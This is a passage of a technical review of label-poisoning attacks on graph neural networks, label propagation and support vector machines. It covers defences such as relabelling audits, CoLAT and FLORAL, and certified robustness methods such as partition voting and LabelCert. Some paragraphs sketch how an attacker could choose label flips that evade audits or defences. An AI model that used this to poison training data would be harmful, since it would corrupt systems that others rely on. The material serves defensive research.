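Dey and Islam compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. When they used the poisoned network itself to find the neighbours, the check ranked a flipped dog-or-cat image as more suspicious than a clean one only 55 per cent of the time, close to guessing, because the network had already learned to group the flipped images with their new classes. When they used DINOv2, a separate image network, the figure rose to 97 per cent.

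An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that it misses. When the attacker did this on dogs and cats, the audit based on class averages found only 1.4 per cent of the flips. But limiting the attack to such flips also weakened it, and the backdoor worked on only about 24 per cent of dogs after the defender had deleted the most suspicious images. The attacker in this test could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, so a stronger attacker might do better. DINOv2 also recognises CIFAR-10's classes very well, and might be less help with medical scans.

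Dey and Islam tested only supervised networks. In a semi-supervised learner with four labels per class, each class average would come from four images, so one mislabeled image would contribute a quarter of it. Checking all 40 labels by hand would be more reliable than the audit. The audit looks more useful for a learner with thousands of given labels, which are too many to review quickly but enough to give a steady average for each class.

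## How well do relabelling and robust training limit the damage?

Checking labels by hand is the most direct defence, because correcting a flipped label completely undoes its effect. A reviewer can check the 140 training labels of Cora-ML in an afternoon. With thousands of labels, the reviewer has to decide which to check, and the attacker's own ranking of labels is a good guide. Other defences change how the learner trains, so that undetected wrong labels do less harm.

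### Which labels should a reviewer check first?

Franci and colleagues tested two defences against an attacker who flipped the 10 per cent of labels with the highest MIR, the number of unlabelled inputs for which a label has most of the direct influence. The defender either rechecked the labels with the highest MIR or labelled new inputs, and in both cases had time for a third as many labels as the attacker had flipped. With 3,250 labelled digits, for example, the attacker flipped 325 labels and the defender rechecked or added 108.

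The table shows the percentage of unlabelled inputs that label propagation got wrong when a quarter of the inputs had labels.

| Data set | No attack | Attack, no countermeasure | Attack, new labels added | Attack, influential labels rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 23.8 |
| rcv1 | 6.9 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 20.3 |

Rechecking removed 44, 65 and 49 per cent of the error that the attack added on the three data sets, while new labels removed only 9, 5 and 8 per cent. Franci and colleagues say in one place that rechecking more than halves the error rate, but in these tests the total error fell by only 33 to 43 per cent.

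Rechecking also helped the random forest that trained on the inferred labels. Its error fell from 6.9 to 1.0 per cent on new digits and from 14.0 to 8.2 per cent on news stories. The forest's results for photographs are less reliable, because its error without a countermeasure was 44.1 per cent in this experiment but 25.7 per cent in the main comparison, even though the attack should be the same.

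The defender can recompute and use the attacker's ranking after the attack because MIR depends only on the similarities between inputs and on which inputs have labels, and flipping a label changes neither.

In this experiment, that made the defender's job unrealistically easy. The attacker had flipped the top 325 labels and the defender checked the top 108, so all 108 were wrong. Checking 325 would have undone the whole attack. A real attacker might choose labels differently, and Franci and colleagues didn't test rechecking against any other attack. In the earlier example where flipping p and q together does the most damage, a defender guided by MIR would check m and n and find nothing wrong.

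An attacker who expected the check could skip the top 108 labels and flip the next 325, so the reviewer would find no errors. The error rate would probably be higher than the 17.1 per cent in the table, because the attacker would make all the flips that survived the check in the experiment and 108 more. It would probably still be lower than 29.9 per cent, because the most influential labels would be correct, so the check helps even against an attacker who knows about it. The defender could also check a few random labels further down the ranking, and check the rest if even one had a suspicious mistake.

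Adding new labels helped so little partly because 108 labels enlarge a set of 3,250 by only 3 per cent. New labels can outweigh a flipped label only if they influence the same inputs. Placing them near the most influential labels might work better, but Franci and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Using communities to steady the network

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence together with their LafAK attack, and later papers call it CP, for "community-preserving". It trains a graph neural network on a second task, predicting each node's community, which doesn't depend on the given labels. A community is a group of nodes with many links among themselves, such as papers that often cite one another.

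Mengmei Zhang describes how it works. The defender first uses an existing method to turn each node's position in the graph into a short list of numbers, then sorts the nodes into groups with similar lists. The network trains on both tasks at once, with the combined loss

$$\mathrm{Loss} = \mathrm{Loss}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{Loss}_{\text{community}}.$$

The two tasks share the network's lower layers, and an attacker who can only change labels can't change the communities. If the shared layers fit a flipped label too closely, they should become worse at predicting communities, and the second term penalises this.

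In the original tests, CP made the network substantially more accurate under attack. It helped less on PubMed, which Mengmei Zhang attributes to that graph's weaker community structure. A more common defence gave no protection. It compares each labelled node with the most similar labelled nodes and removes or relabels those that don't match. This method needs many labels, because with only about 20 per class, the labelled nodes most similar to a given node may well belong to other classes.

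CP did much worse in later tests by Bissessur and colleagues. Under LafAK, the attack it was designed to resist, it left the network less accurate than no defence at all on Cora-ML and Citeseer, at every budget from 5 to 30 per cent. On PubMed, it helped at three of the four budgets. (Bissessur and colleagues at one point describe CP as correcting labels before training, which the original doesn't do, although their appendix describes it properly.)

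One possible reason for the difference is that Bissessur and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. Good settings can also stop an undefended network from fitting its labels too closely, which leaves less for CP to improve.

CP is also based on a questionable idea, that the damage comes from overfitting to flipped labels. If the network had only memorised each flipped label as an exception, its other predictions would have stayed nearly as accurate. The large fall in accuracy suggests that it learned a more general pattern from the flipped labels.

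### Why methods for random noise can fail

Because few defences are designed for label poisoning, researchers often test methods built for accidental label errors. Bissessur and colleagues tested three of these methods on graphs. RTGNN treats the labels that the network fits easily as correct and corrects others that look wrong. PIGNN estimates whether pairs of nodes belong to the same class, on the theory that these estimates are more reliable than individual labels. CRGNN makes altered copies of the graph and trains the network to treat each node the same way in every copy.

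RTGNN's rule makes sense for random errors, because a wrong label usually has correct labels around it that contradict it, which makes it hard for the network to fit. An attacker prefers to poison labels that influence many nodes and have few others to contradict them, and the network may fit those as easily as correct ones. A correct label on an unusual node can also look wrong because it is hard to fit.

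An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also put the correct labels of a class in the minority. Suppose the two most common classes in Cora-ML have 60 of the 140 training labels, and the attacker can flip 30 per cent of all the labels, which is 42. Random errors at that rate in every class would leave most labels in each class correct. But if the attacker makes all 42 flips between the two common classes, 70 per cent of their labels are wrong, and a method that relies on the majority would learn the two classes the wrong way round.

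Lingam and colleagues found that chosen flips do much more damage than random ones. RTGNN's developers had reported that it coped well when up to 40 per cent of labels were wrong at random, with all the errors in each class going to the same other class. Lingam and colleagues' two-class attacks produce the same general kind of error, but the attacker chooses which nodes to mislabel. These attacks severely damaged RTGNN's performance with only 10 per cent of the labels flipped.

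Some research now examines label errors that are neither purely random nor chosen by an attacker. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) introduced BeGIN, a set of ten graphs with six kinds of label error. For some kinds, the chance of an error depends on a node's links, its features or how confident a model is about it. For others, a language model imitates the mistakes of human annotators. These errors resemble honest mistakes more closely than random flips do, but a method that handles them could still fail against flips chosen to do the most harm.

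### Training against simulated attacks

Adversarial training takes a different approach by attacking the learner during training, so that it gets used to wrong labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, developed a version called FLORAL for support vector machines. These classify an input $x$ by a weighted vote of the training labels:

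$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, S(x, x_j) + b\Big)$$

Here $S$ measures similarity, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight that training gives to label $j$, which can be zero for many labels. In each round, FLORAL lists the labels with the largest weights, flips a few of them at random, and adjusts the weights slightly to fit the changed labels. The next round starts from the new weights. The random choice keeps the simulated attack from always flipping the same labels.

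Bal and colleagues flip the labels that hold the boundary between the classes in place. They explain that this does more harm than flipping the labels that would increase the model's loss the most, because those belong to inputs far from the boundary, where a wrong label is easy to recognise. They report that their defence, FLORAL, stayed more accurate than rival defences as the attacker's budget grew. They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a stable solution, but this doesn't limit how much damage an attack can do.

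FLORAL is a supervised method, so it makes no use of unlabelled data. Bal and Muehlebach later worked with Bissessur on CoLAT, which applies a similar idea to graph neural networks. CoLAT trains two networks, a classifier and a detector that looks for suspicious labels. Each round has four steps:

1. The classifier trains for one step on the current labels.
2. The detector trains to give linked nodes similar lists of numbers if their labels match, and less similar ones if their labels differ.
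3. Each labelled node gets a score for how badly it fits in with its neighbours.
4. The nodes with the highest scores get new labels, which the classifier trains on in the next round.

The score is an average over the node's links. Let $z_i$ be the detector's list of numbers for node $i$, scaled to have length 1, so that $z_i \cdot z_j$ is 1 for identical lists. The link between nodes $i$ and $j$ contributes

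$$\begin{cases} 1 - z_i \cdot z_j & \text{if their labels match,} \\ \max(0,\ z_i \cdot z_j - \gamma) & \text{if their labels differ.} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 (not the kernel width from label propagation). If the margin is 0.5 and every link has a similarity of 0.9, a node that matches all its neighbours scores 0.1 and a node that matches none scores 0.4.

This formula needs a label at both ends of a link. If the 140 labelled nodes of Cora-ML are scattered at random, only about 23 of the dataset's 9,386 links join two labelled nodes. The detector would therefore need a substitute for the missing labels, such as the classifier's predictions, but Bissessur and colleagues don't specify one when they describe the method.

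In the fourth step, CoLAT changes up to 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the labels, depending on the setting. It gives each selected node the class with the highest loss, excluding the node's current label. This is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. CoLAT therefore doesn't estimate the correct label, and it restores one only when the correct class is also the one rated least likely.

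### How well does CoLAT work?

Bissessur and colleagues compared CoLAT with the other defences on Cora-ML. The kernel attack in the table flips labels between two classes, while the multi-class attack can use any class. Both attacks come from Lingam and colleagues. The figures are percentage accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Defence | No attack | Kernel attack, 10% | Kernel attack, 30% | Multi-class attack, 10% | Multi-class attack, 30% |
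|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| CP | 81.2 | 65.6 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 37.6 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 58.9 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| CRGNN | 80.9 | 63.1 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 34.2 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 |

At a budget of 5 per cent, CoLAT was 83.1 per cent accurate under the kernel attack and 82.3 per cent under the multi-class one, about the same as an undefended network on clean labels. At 30 per cent, it recovered most of the lost accuracy under the multi-class attack but only about a fifth of it under the kernel attack. One likely reason is that the kernel attack targets two classes and, at this budget, can make most of their labels wrong.

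Checking labels by hand would work better than CoLAT at this scale. A reviewer who could recognise the right class would restore the full 82.7 per cent by checking Cora-ML's 280 training and validation labels. CoLAT is more useful when there are too many labels to check or reviewers can't judge them.

One run shows that CoLAT doesn't work mainly by correcting labels. The multi-class attack had flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored ten of them and changed seven to a different wrong class, but it also flipped 13 correct labels. If the other 11 flipped labels stayed as they were, the number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31. Accuracy still improved by about 12 percentage points. In another run, under the kernel attack, CoLAT restored no labels and accuracy rose by about 10 points.

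The remaining errors were probably less harmful than the ones the attacker chose. The labels also keep changing during training, which makes it harder for the network to settle on a wrong pattern. When Bissessur and colleagues used the detector to correct labels only once, before training, the gain under a 20 per cent multi-class attack was about 8 points, compared with about 26 for the full method.

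Which nodes are relabelled also matters. In most tests, relabelling the nodes that fitted in best with their neighbours left the network less accurate than it was with no defence. Under a 30 per cent multi-class attack, choosing nodes by the classifier's own loss gained about 5 points, while choosing them with the detector gained about 31. Bissessur and colleagues did not report a test with randomly chosen nodes, which would have shown how much of the gain comes simply from changing labels during training.

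### Where does CoLAT do worse?

PIGNN beat CoLAT in several tests. On Citeseer, under a 20 per cent multi-class attack, PIGNN was 69.8 per cent accurate, while CoLAT reached 62.0 per cent, barely more than the undefended network's 61.7. PIGNN also did slightly better on PubMed under a 10 per cent multi-class attack (79.8 against 78.4 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance.

Bissessur and colleagues write that CoLAT beat every other defence on two networks of scientific co-authors in all but one test, but their results show at least three exceptions. RTGNN beat it once and PIGNN twice, by about two percentage points each time. On Amazon Photo, a network of products that people buy together, CoLAT was slightly less accurate than no defence at a 5 per cent budget.

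PIGNN has a practical disadvantage on large graphs because it compares every pair of nodes. With 34,493 nodes, it needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had. CoLAT looks only at existing links and took about eight seconds, compared with four for an undefended network. It also ran on the much larger OGBN-ArXiv. At a budget of 30 per cent, it raised accuracy there from 47.4 to 61.8 per cent under the kernel attack, but only from 20.7 to 24.9 per cent under the multi-class attack. (Bissessur and colleagues had to split this graph into pieces to compute the attacks, so the full attacks might do more damage.)

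CoLAT gains much less on graphs without homophily, because a node's correct label there often differs from its neighbours' labels. The table compares CoLAT with no defence on two such graphs: Actor, which links actors who appear together, and Amazon Ratings, another network of products.

| Graph | Defence | No attack | Kernel attack, 30% | Multi-class attack, 10% | Multi-class attack, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
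| Actor | None | 29.4 | – | 20.0 | 10.8 |
| Actor | CoLAT | 27.8 | – | 24.4 | 14.4 |
| Amazon Ratings | None | 44.1 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 16.6 |
| Amazon Ratings | CoLAT | 38.9 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 14.1 |

On Amazon Ratings, the defence lowered performance by about five percentage points even without an attack, and it made the multi-class attack more damaging at both budgets. On Actor, a detector that ignored the links did slightly better than the graph-based one under the multi-class attack.

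### Has anyone designed an attack against these defences?

Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against three attacks, all of which choose flips without taking the defence into account. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to CoLAT might do more damage, but argue that it would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to predict which nodes the detector picks in every round and how the classifier responds.

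Attacks on image recognition models have done much better when fitted to the actual model, which is a reason for caution. Lingam and colleagues found the opposite for label poisoning, but they didn't have CoLAT to test against.

An attacker may be able to evade CoLAT without simulating the whole defence. CoLAT looks for labels that disagree with their neighbours, so the attacker could restrict the linear attack to labels that would still fit their neighbours after being flipped, such as those of nodes on the border between two classes. This would take hardly any extra computation, because each flip has a fixed effect in the linear attack and the attacker can leave some out. These flips would probably do less damage than the usual ones to an undefended network, but they might do more against CoLAT, particularly if the detector then used its changes on correct labels instead.

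## Can a prediction be proved safe from a given number of flips?

A defence that survives three attacks may still fail against a fourth, because a failed attack shows only that one way of choosing flips didn't work. A certificate is a proof that no set of flips within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Retraining the learner on every set of flips is rarely practical, so certificates rely on some property of the learner that removes the need to check each set separately.

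A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof shows only that it won't change. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the learner classifies correctly and whose predictions no attack within the budget can change.

A certificate is useful even if the labels are already poisoned. Suppose a defender computes it on the poisoned labels and finds that no set of 17 or fewer flips changes a prediction. If the attacker made at most 17 flips, undoing them wouldn't change the prediction, so the clean labels would have given the same answer.

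### Dividing the labels and taking a vote

The most common certificate comes from Levine and Feizi's 2021 work on images. The defender divides the labels into groups, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote on every prediction. All the models can use the unlabelled data, because an attacker who only flips labels can't change it. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that in Levine and Feizi's version for label attacks, a network first learns features from all the images without labels. Each model then trains on those features and its own group's labels.

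Each label belongs to one group, so a flip can affect only one model and change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. A prediction with $n_1$ votes for the leading class and $n_2$ for the runner-up therefore survives any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If ties go to the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the lead.)

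Suppose 80 models cast 55 votes for one class, 20 for a second and 5 for a third. The lead is 35, so the prediction survives any 17 flips. In the worst case, 17 flips move 17 votes from the first class to the second, and the first still wins by 38 to 37. An eighteenth flip could change the prediction by making it 37 to 38.

For the proof to hold, the grouping must not depend on the labels, or a flip could move labels between groups and affect several models. Gosch and colleagues assign each label to a group using a fixed function of its node's features. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose labels haven't changed always casts the same vote. The defender can ensure this by fixing the random numbers used in training.

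Even a unanimous vote is safe from at most half as many flips as there are models, so a strong guarantee needs many groups. CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels are enough for 1,000 groups, with 50 labels for each model. With this split, half of the test predictions are both correct and safe from any 392 flips.

### Why scarce labels break the vote

Cora-ML has seven classes, and splitting its labels into 281 groups leaves about four labels in each group, even if 40 per cent of all nodes have labels. A unanimous vote could survive 140 flips, but a model trained on four labels has examples of at most four classes and will probably misclassify almost every node in the other classes.

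Gosch and colleagues' vote of 80 networks, described earlier, was only about 40 per cent accurate without pseudo-labels, although it used 843 labels, or about ten per group. With 100 groups, accuracy fell to just over 20 per cent. A single network trained on all the labels was 78.8 per cent accurate. The test design may have contributed to the poor result, because each network trained on only half of its group's labels, or about five, with the other half reserved for choosing which stage of training to keep.

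To make up for the missing labels, Gosch and colleagues add pseudo-labels to each group in two stages:

1. They spread the group's labels along the links of the whole graph and keep the 50 highest-scoring nodes for each class. (They call this label propagation, but their formula lets given labels shift, as in label spreading.)
2. They train a graph neural network on the given labels and these pseudo-labels, then add its 50 most confident predictions for each class.

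A new network then trains on the enlarged set, and its prediction counts as the group's vote. With seven classes, a group of ten labels can gain up to 700 pseudo-labels. This order worked best in most tests, probably because spreading labels along links requires no training and so works better with only ten labels.

The proof still holds when labels are spread within each group, even though one flip could produce dozens of wrong pseudo-labels. A group's pseudo-labels depend only on that group's given labels and on the graph, which the attacker can't change, so a flip can affect only one model's vote. The proof already allows for that vote changing to any class. If the groups shared their pseudo-labels, one flip could affect all 80 votes and the proof would fail.

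### How much does the vote guarantee?

Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so on Cora-ML it was at most about 40 per cent without pseudo-labels, for any number of flips. With pseudo-labels, it started at about 80 per cent, close to the accuracy of the single network, and fell more slowly as the number of flips increased.

The guarantee still covers only small budgets. With 80 models it ends at 40 flips, which is less than 5 per cent of the 843 labels. The attacks on graph neural networks described earlier mostly used budgets of 5 to 30 per cent, and they started from far fewer labels. If Cora-ML had its usual 140 training labels, 80 groups would have an average of fewer than two labels each, and many would have examples of only one class.

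The pseudo-labels are useful only on graphs with homophily. On artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60 per cent of links joined nodes of the same class, and worked well once that share passed 70 per cent. The method is fast for a certificate, taking about six seconds per group on Cora-ML and under nine minutes for all 80. It also ran on the much larger OGBN-ArXiv.

Proving a prediction safe from an attacker who can also change links requires a different proof, because every model uses the same graph. Gosch and colleagues extended the method by dividing the links among the groups as well. On the smaller graphs, this limited them to about ten groups, which gave almost no protection against even one changed label or link.

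### An exact certificate for very wide networks

The voting proof assumes the worst case for every model, so a prediction may survive many more flips than the proof guarantees. An exact certificate gives the true limit. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues describe LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against any poisoning attack. It builds on an inexact certificate against changed node features, from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

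LabelCert uses the neural tangent kernel, which also served as an attack surrogate. If an extremely wide network trains with the loss function of a support vector machine, it gives the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel to measure similarity. For two classes, the score of node $v$ is

$$f(v) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(v,j), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_j \le C.$$

Here $k(v,j)$ is the kernel, $\lambda_j$ is the weight that training gives to label $j$, and $C$ is a setting that limits the weights. The weights depend on the labels, so each label's influence on a prediction is not fixed the way it is in kernel regression. To find the worst case, the defender has to consider both the attacker's flips and how they change the weights.

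Sabanayagam and colleagues combine the attacker's problem and the training problem into one. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a known set of equations and inequalities holds only for the best weights. They add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which limits the solver to weights that training could produce.

The constraints still contain products such as $z_j = \lambda_j y_j$, which standard solvers handle poorly. But $y_j$ can only be +1 or −1, so four linear inequalities can replace the product exactly:

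$$-\lambda_j \le z_j \le \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j - C(1-y_j) \le z_j \le C(1+y_j) - \lambda_j.$$

They force $z_j$ to equal $\lambda_j$ if $y_j$ is +1 and $-\lambda_j$ if $y_j$ is −1. After similar replacements elsewhere, the problem is a mixed-integer linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear but some variables can take only two values. The solver finds the flips that push the node's score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its original sign under those flips, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the flips change the prediction.

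### What did the exact certificate show?

Sabanayagam and colleagues computed two kinds of certificate. The first covers each prediction separately, so the attacker can choose different flips for each node. The second, a collective certificate, assumes the attacker must choose one set of flips for all the test nodes. This assumption is closer to an indiscriminate attack, in which the learner trains only once on the poisoned labels.

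The table gives collective results for a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labels. Each figure is the percentage of predictions, right or wrong, that stay the same under the worst possible set of flips.

| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Simplified, linear network | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
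| Network that ignores links | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

The first two flips cause most of the damage, and the next few add little. Sabanayagam and colleagues found a similar plateau on other graphs and left its cause as an open question. One possible explanation is that, with two classes, the attacker does best by pushing nearly all nodes into one class. Nodes the learner already placed in that class don't change, so extra flips of the same kind gain nothing.

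Using the graph's links made predictions safer when the attacker could flip only a few labels. On artificial graphs, having more links and greater homophily (the tendency of linked nodes to share a label) also helped. No type of network was the most robust on every graph. Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which carry earlier features forward to later layers, made little difference or made them easier to poison.

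Individual predictions were more fragile with more classes. On Citeseer, with six classes and 120 labels, the graph convolutional network was 66 per cent accurate on clean data. When the attacker could choose different flips for each node, its certified accuracy was 10.7 per cent against one flip and zero against two. The linear network's certified accuracy was 35.3 per cent and 9.3 per cent, respectively.

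These results apply only to small label sets because the number of two-valued variables grows with the number of labels, and the solving time can grow exponentially. With only 20 labels, the collective certificate on two-class Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. The full seven-class version was too slow even for single predictions, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a looser certificate that took about 20 minutes per node. On Citeseer, the looser certificate gave almost the same results as the exact one.

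The certificate is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units differs from the support vector machine by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. The fraction is about 0.5 for 64 units and 0.09 for 10,000. But nobody has calculated the constant for a particular network, so a user can't tell whether the difference is small enough for the guarantee to hold.

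### Making the exact certificate faster

Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the slow solver by choosing a very small $C$. They prove that if

$$\max_i \sum_j |k(i,j)| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are labelled inputs, training gives every label the maximum weight $C$, whatever the labels are. The score is then just $C$ times the sum of $y_j\,k(v,j)$. The attacker can no longer affect the weights, and each flip shifts the score by a fixed amount.

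Finding the fewest flips that reverse one prediction is now easy. The defender sorts the labels that support the prediction by their contribution and flips them, largest first, until the sign changes. For a single prediction, this greedy search always finds the smallest set of flips, because the shifts add up and so no other set of the same size moves the score further.

The same argument gives an exact certificate for label propagation, whose predictions are also weighted sums with fixed weights. Suppose four labels support a prediction with influences of 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, and one label with an influence of 0.2 opposes it, so the prediction is 0.6. Flipping one of the two most influential labels lowers it to 0.1, and flipping both lowers it to −0.4. The prediction is therefore safe from any one flip but not from two. Anyone with the table of influences can calculate this for every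 unlabelled input.

A very small $C$ limits the learner to little more than a vote weighted by similarity, because training no longer gives some labels more weight than others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stays competitive, while Gosch and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as a drawback of the method.

Their certificate is the first exact certificate against poisoning that works on neural networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions were safe from 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels. The original voting method certifies no predictions beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also extended the method to kernel regression.

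They then used the exact certificates to improve the voting proof. In the example with 80 models, suppose the defender knows that changing any model's vote takes at least three flips. Overturning the result requires changing 18 votes, or 54 flips, so the prediction is safe from any 53 flips instead of 17. In practice the number of flips needed varies between models, and an algorithm finds the set of votes that would overturn the result with the fewest flips.

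With kernel regression on CIFAR-10, ten groups gave a median guarantee of 219 flips for correctly classified photographs, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. With ten groups, the ordinary voting proof can guarantee a prediction against at most five flips. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. These results depend on the settings, as more groups helped when regularisation was weaker. A single model also did better than a vote in several tests, which suggests that dividing the labels can make a robust learner more fragile.

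These image tests had tens of thousands of labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues didn't test graphs. Their results don't show how much either method would guarantee with 40 or 140 labels.

### Counting the fewest flips for a linear classifier

The fewest flips needed to change a prediction can be hard to find even for simple supervised learners. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study this number for one test input and two classes in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. Their attacker doesn't know how the victim trains the classifier, so they define robustness as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the attacker's class.

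They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they calculate lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original labels it gets wrong.

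The lower and upper bounds are often far apart. For handwritten zeros and fours, with 1,404 training examples, the lower bound averaged 0.03 flips and the upper bound 10.8. On census data with 80,136 examples, they averaged 87 and 2,542. In one case, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier classify a zero as a four.

This measure doesn't prove that a particular learner's prediction is safe. It requires a classifier that fits every label, but a real learner may not fit them all, so its prediction may change after fewer flips. Training may also produce a different classifier from the one the attacker needs. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that gave their upper bound for the zeros and fours and trained a new classifier, the test inputs got the attacker's class only 17 per cent of the time on average.

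### How far apart are attacks and guarantees?

An attack shows that accuracy can fall to a certain level, while a certificate shows that it can't fall below another. If both concern the same learner, labels and budget, the worst case lies between them. With an exact collective certificate, the two levels are equal because the solver's answer is also the most damaging attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues found a single flip that halves the accuracy of a very wide graph convolutional network on the Karate Club, a small social network.

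Certificates for single predictions can make a learner look much weaker than it is against an indiscriminate attack. On two-class Cora-ML, four flips can change any one prediction, so no prediction is certified on its own. But the collective certificate shows that no set of four flips can change more than about 56 per cent of the graph convolutional network's predictions on average. Gosch and colleagues' voting certificate also treats predictions separately, so its certified accuracy probably understates how well the vote would withstand one set of flips.

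The published attacks on graph neural networks can't show how large that gap is, because they target single networks instead of votes. Gosch and colleagues tried one attack on a vote of 800 networks, using link changes that another method had chosen to harm a single network. It barely reduced accuracy, but an attack designed for the vote might reduce it more.

Gosch and colleagues also compared their vote with LabelCert on two-class Cora-ML. At a budget of 5 per cent, certified accuracy was 66.5 per cent for the vote and 68.7 per cent for LabelCert, but the vote's result varied widely between runs, so the difference means little. At a budget of 10 per cent, certified accuracy was 36.2 per cent for the vote and 32.6 per cent for LabelCert. The vote can score higher than an exact certificate because the two methods certify different learners, and a vote may be harder to poison than a single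 network.

Attacks and exact certificates can also give different rankings of learners' robustness. Liu, Huang and Yi found the simplified, linear graph network the easiest to poison, while Sabanayagam and colleagues found it, on average, at least as robust as the graph convolutional network on every data set. Both results may be correct, because the studies used different data and the certificates assume infinite width. But many attacks choose their flips using a linear model, and such flips may work best against a linear network.
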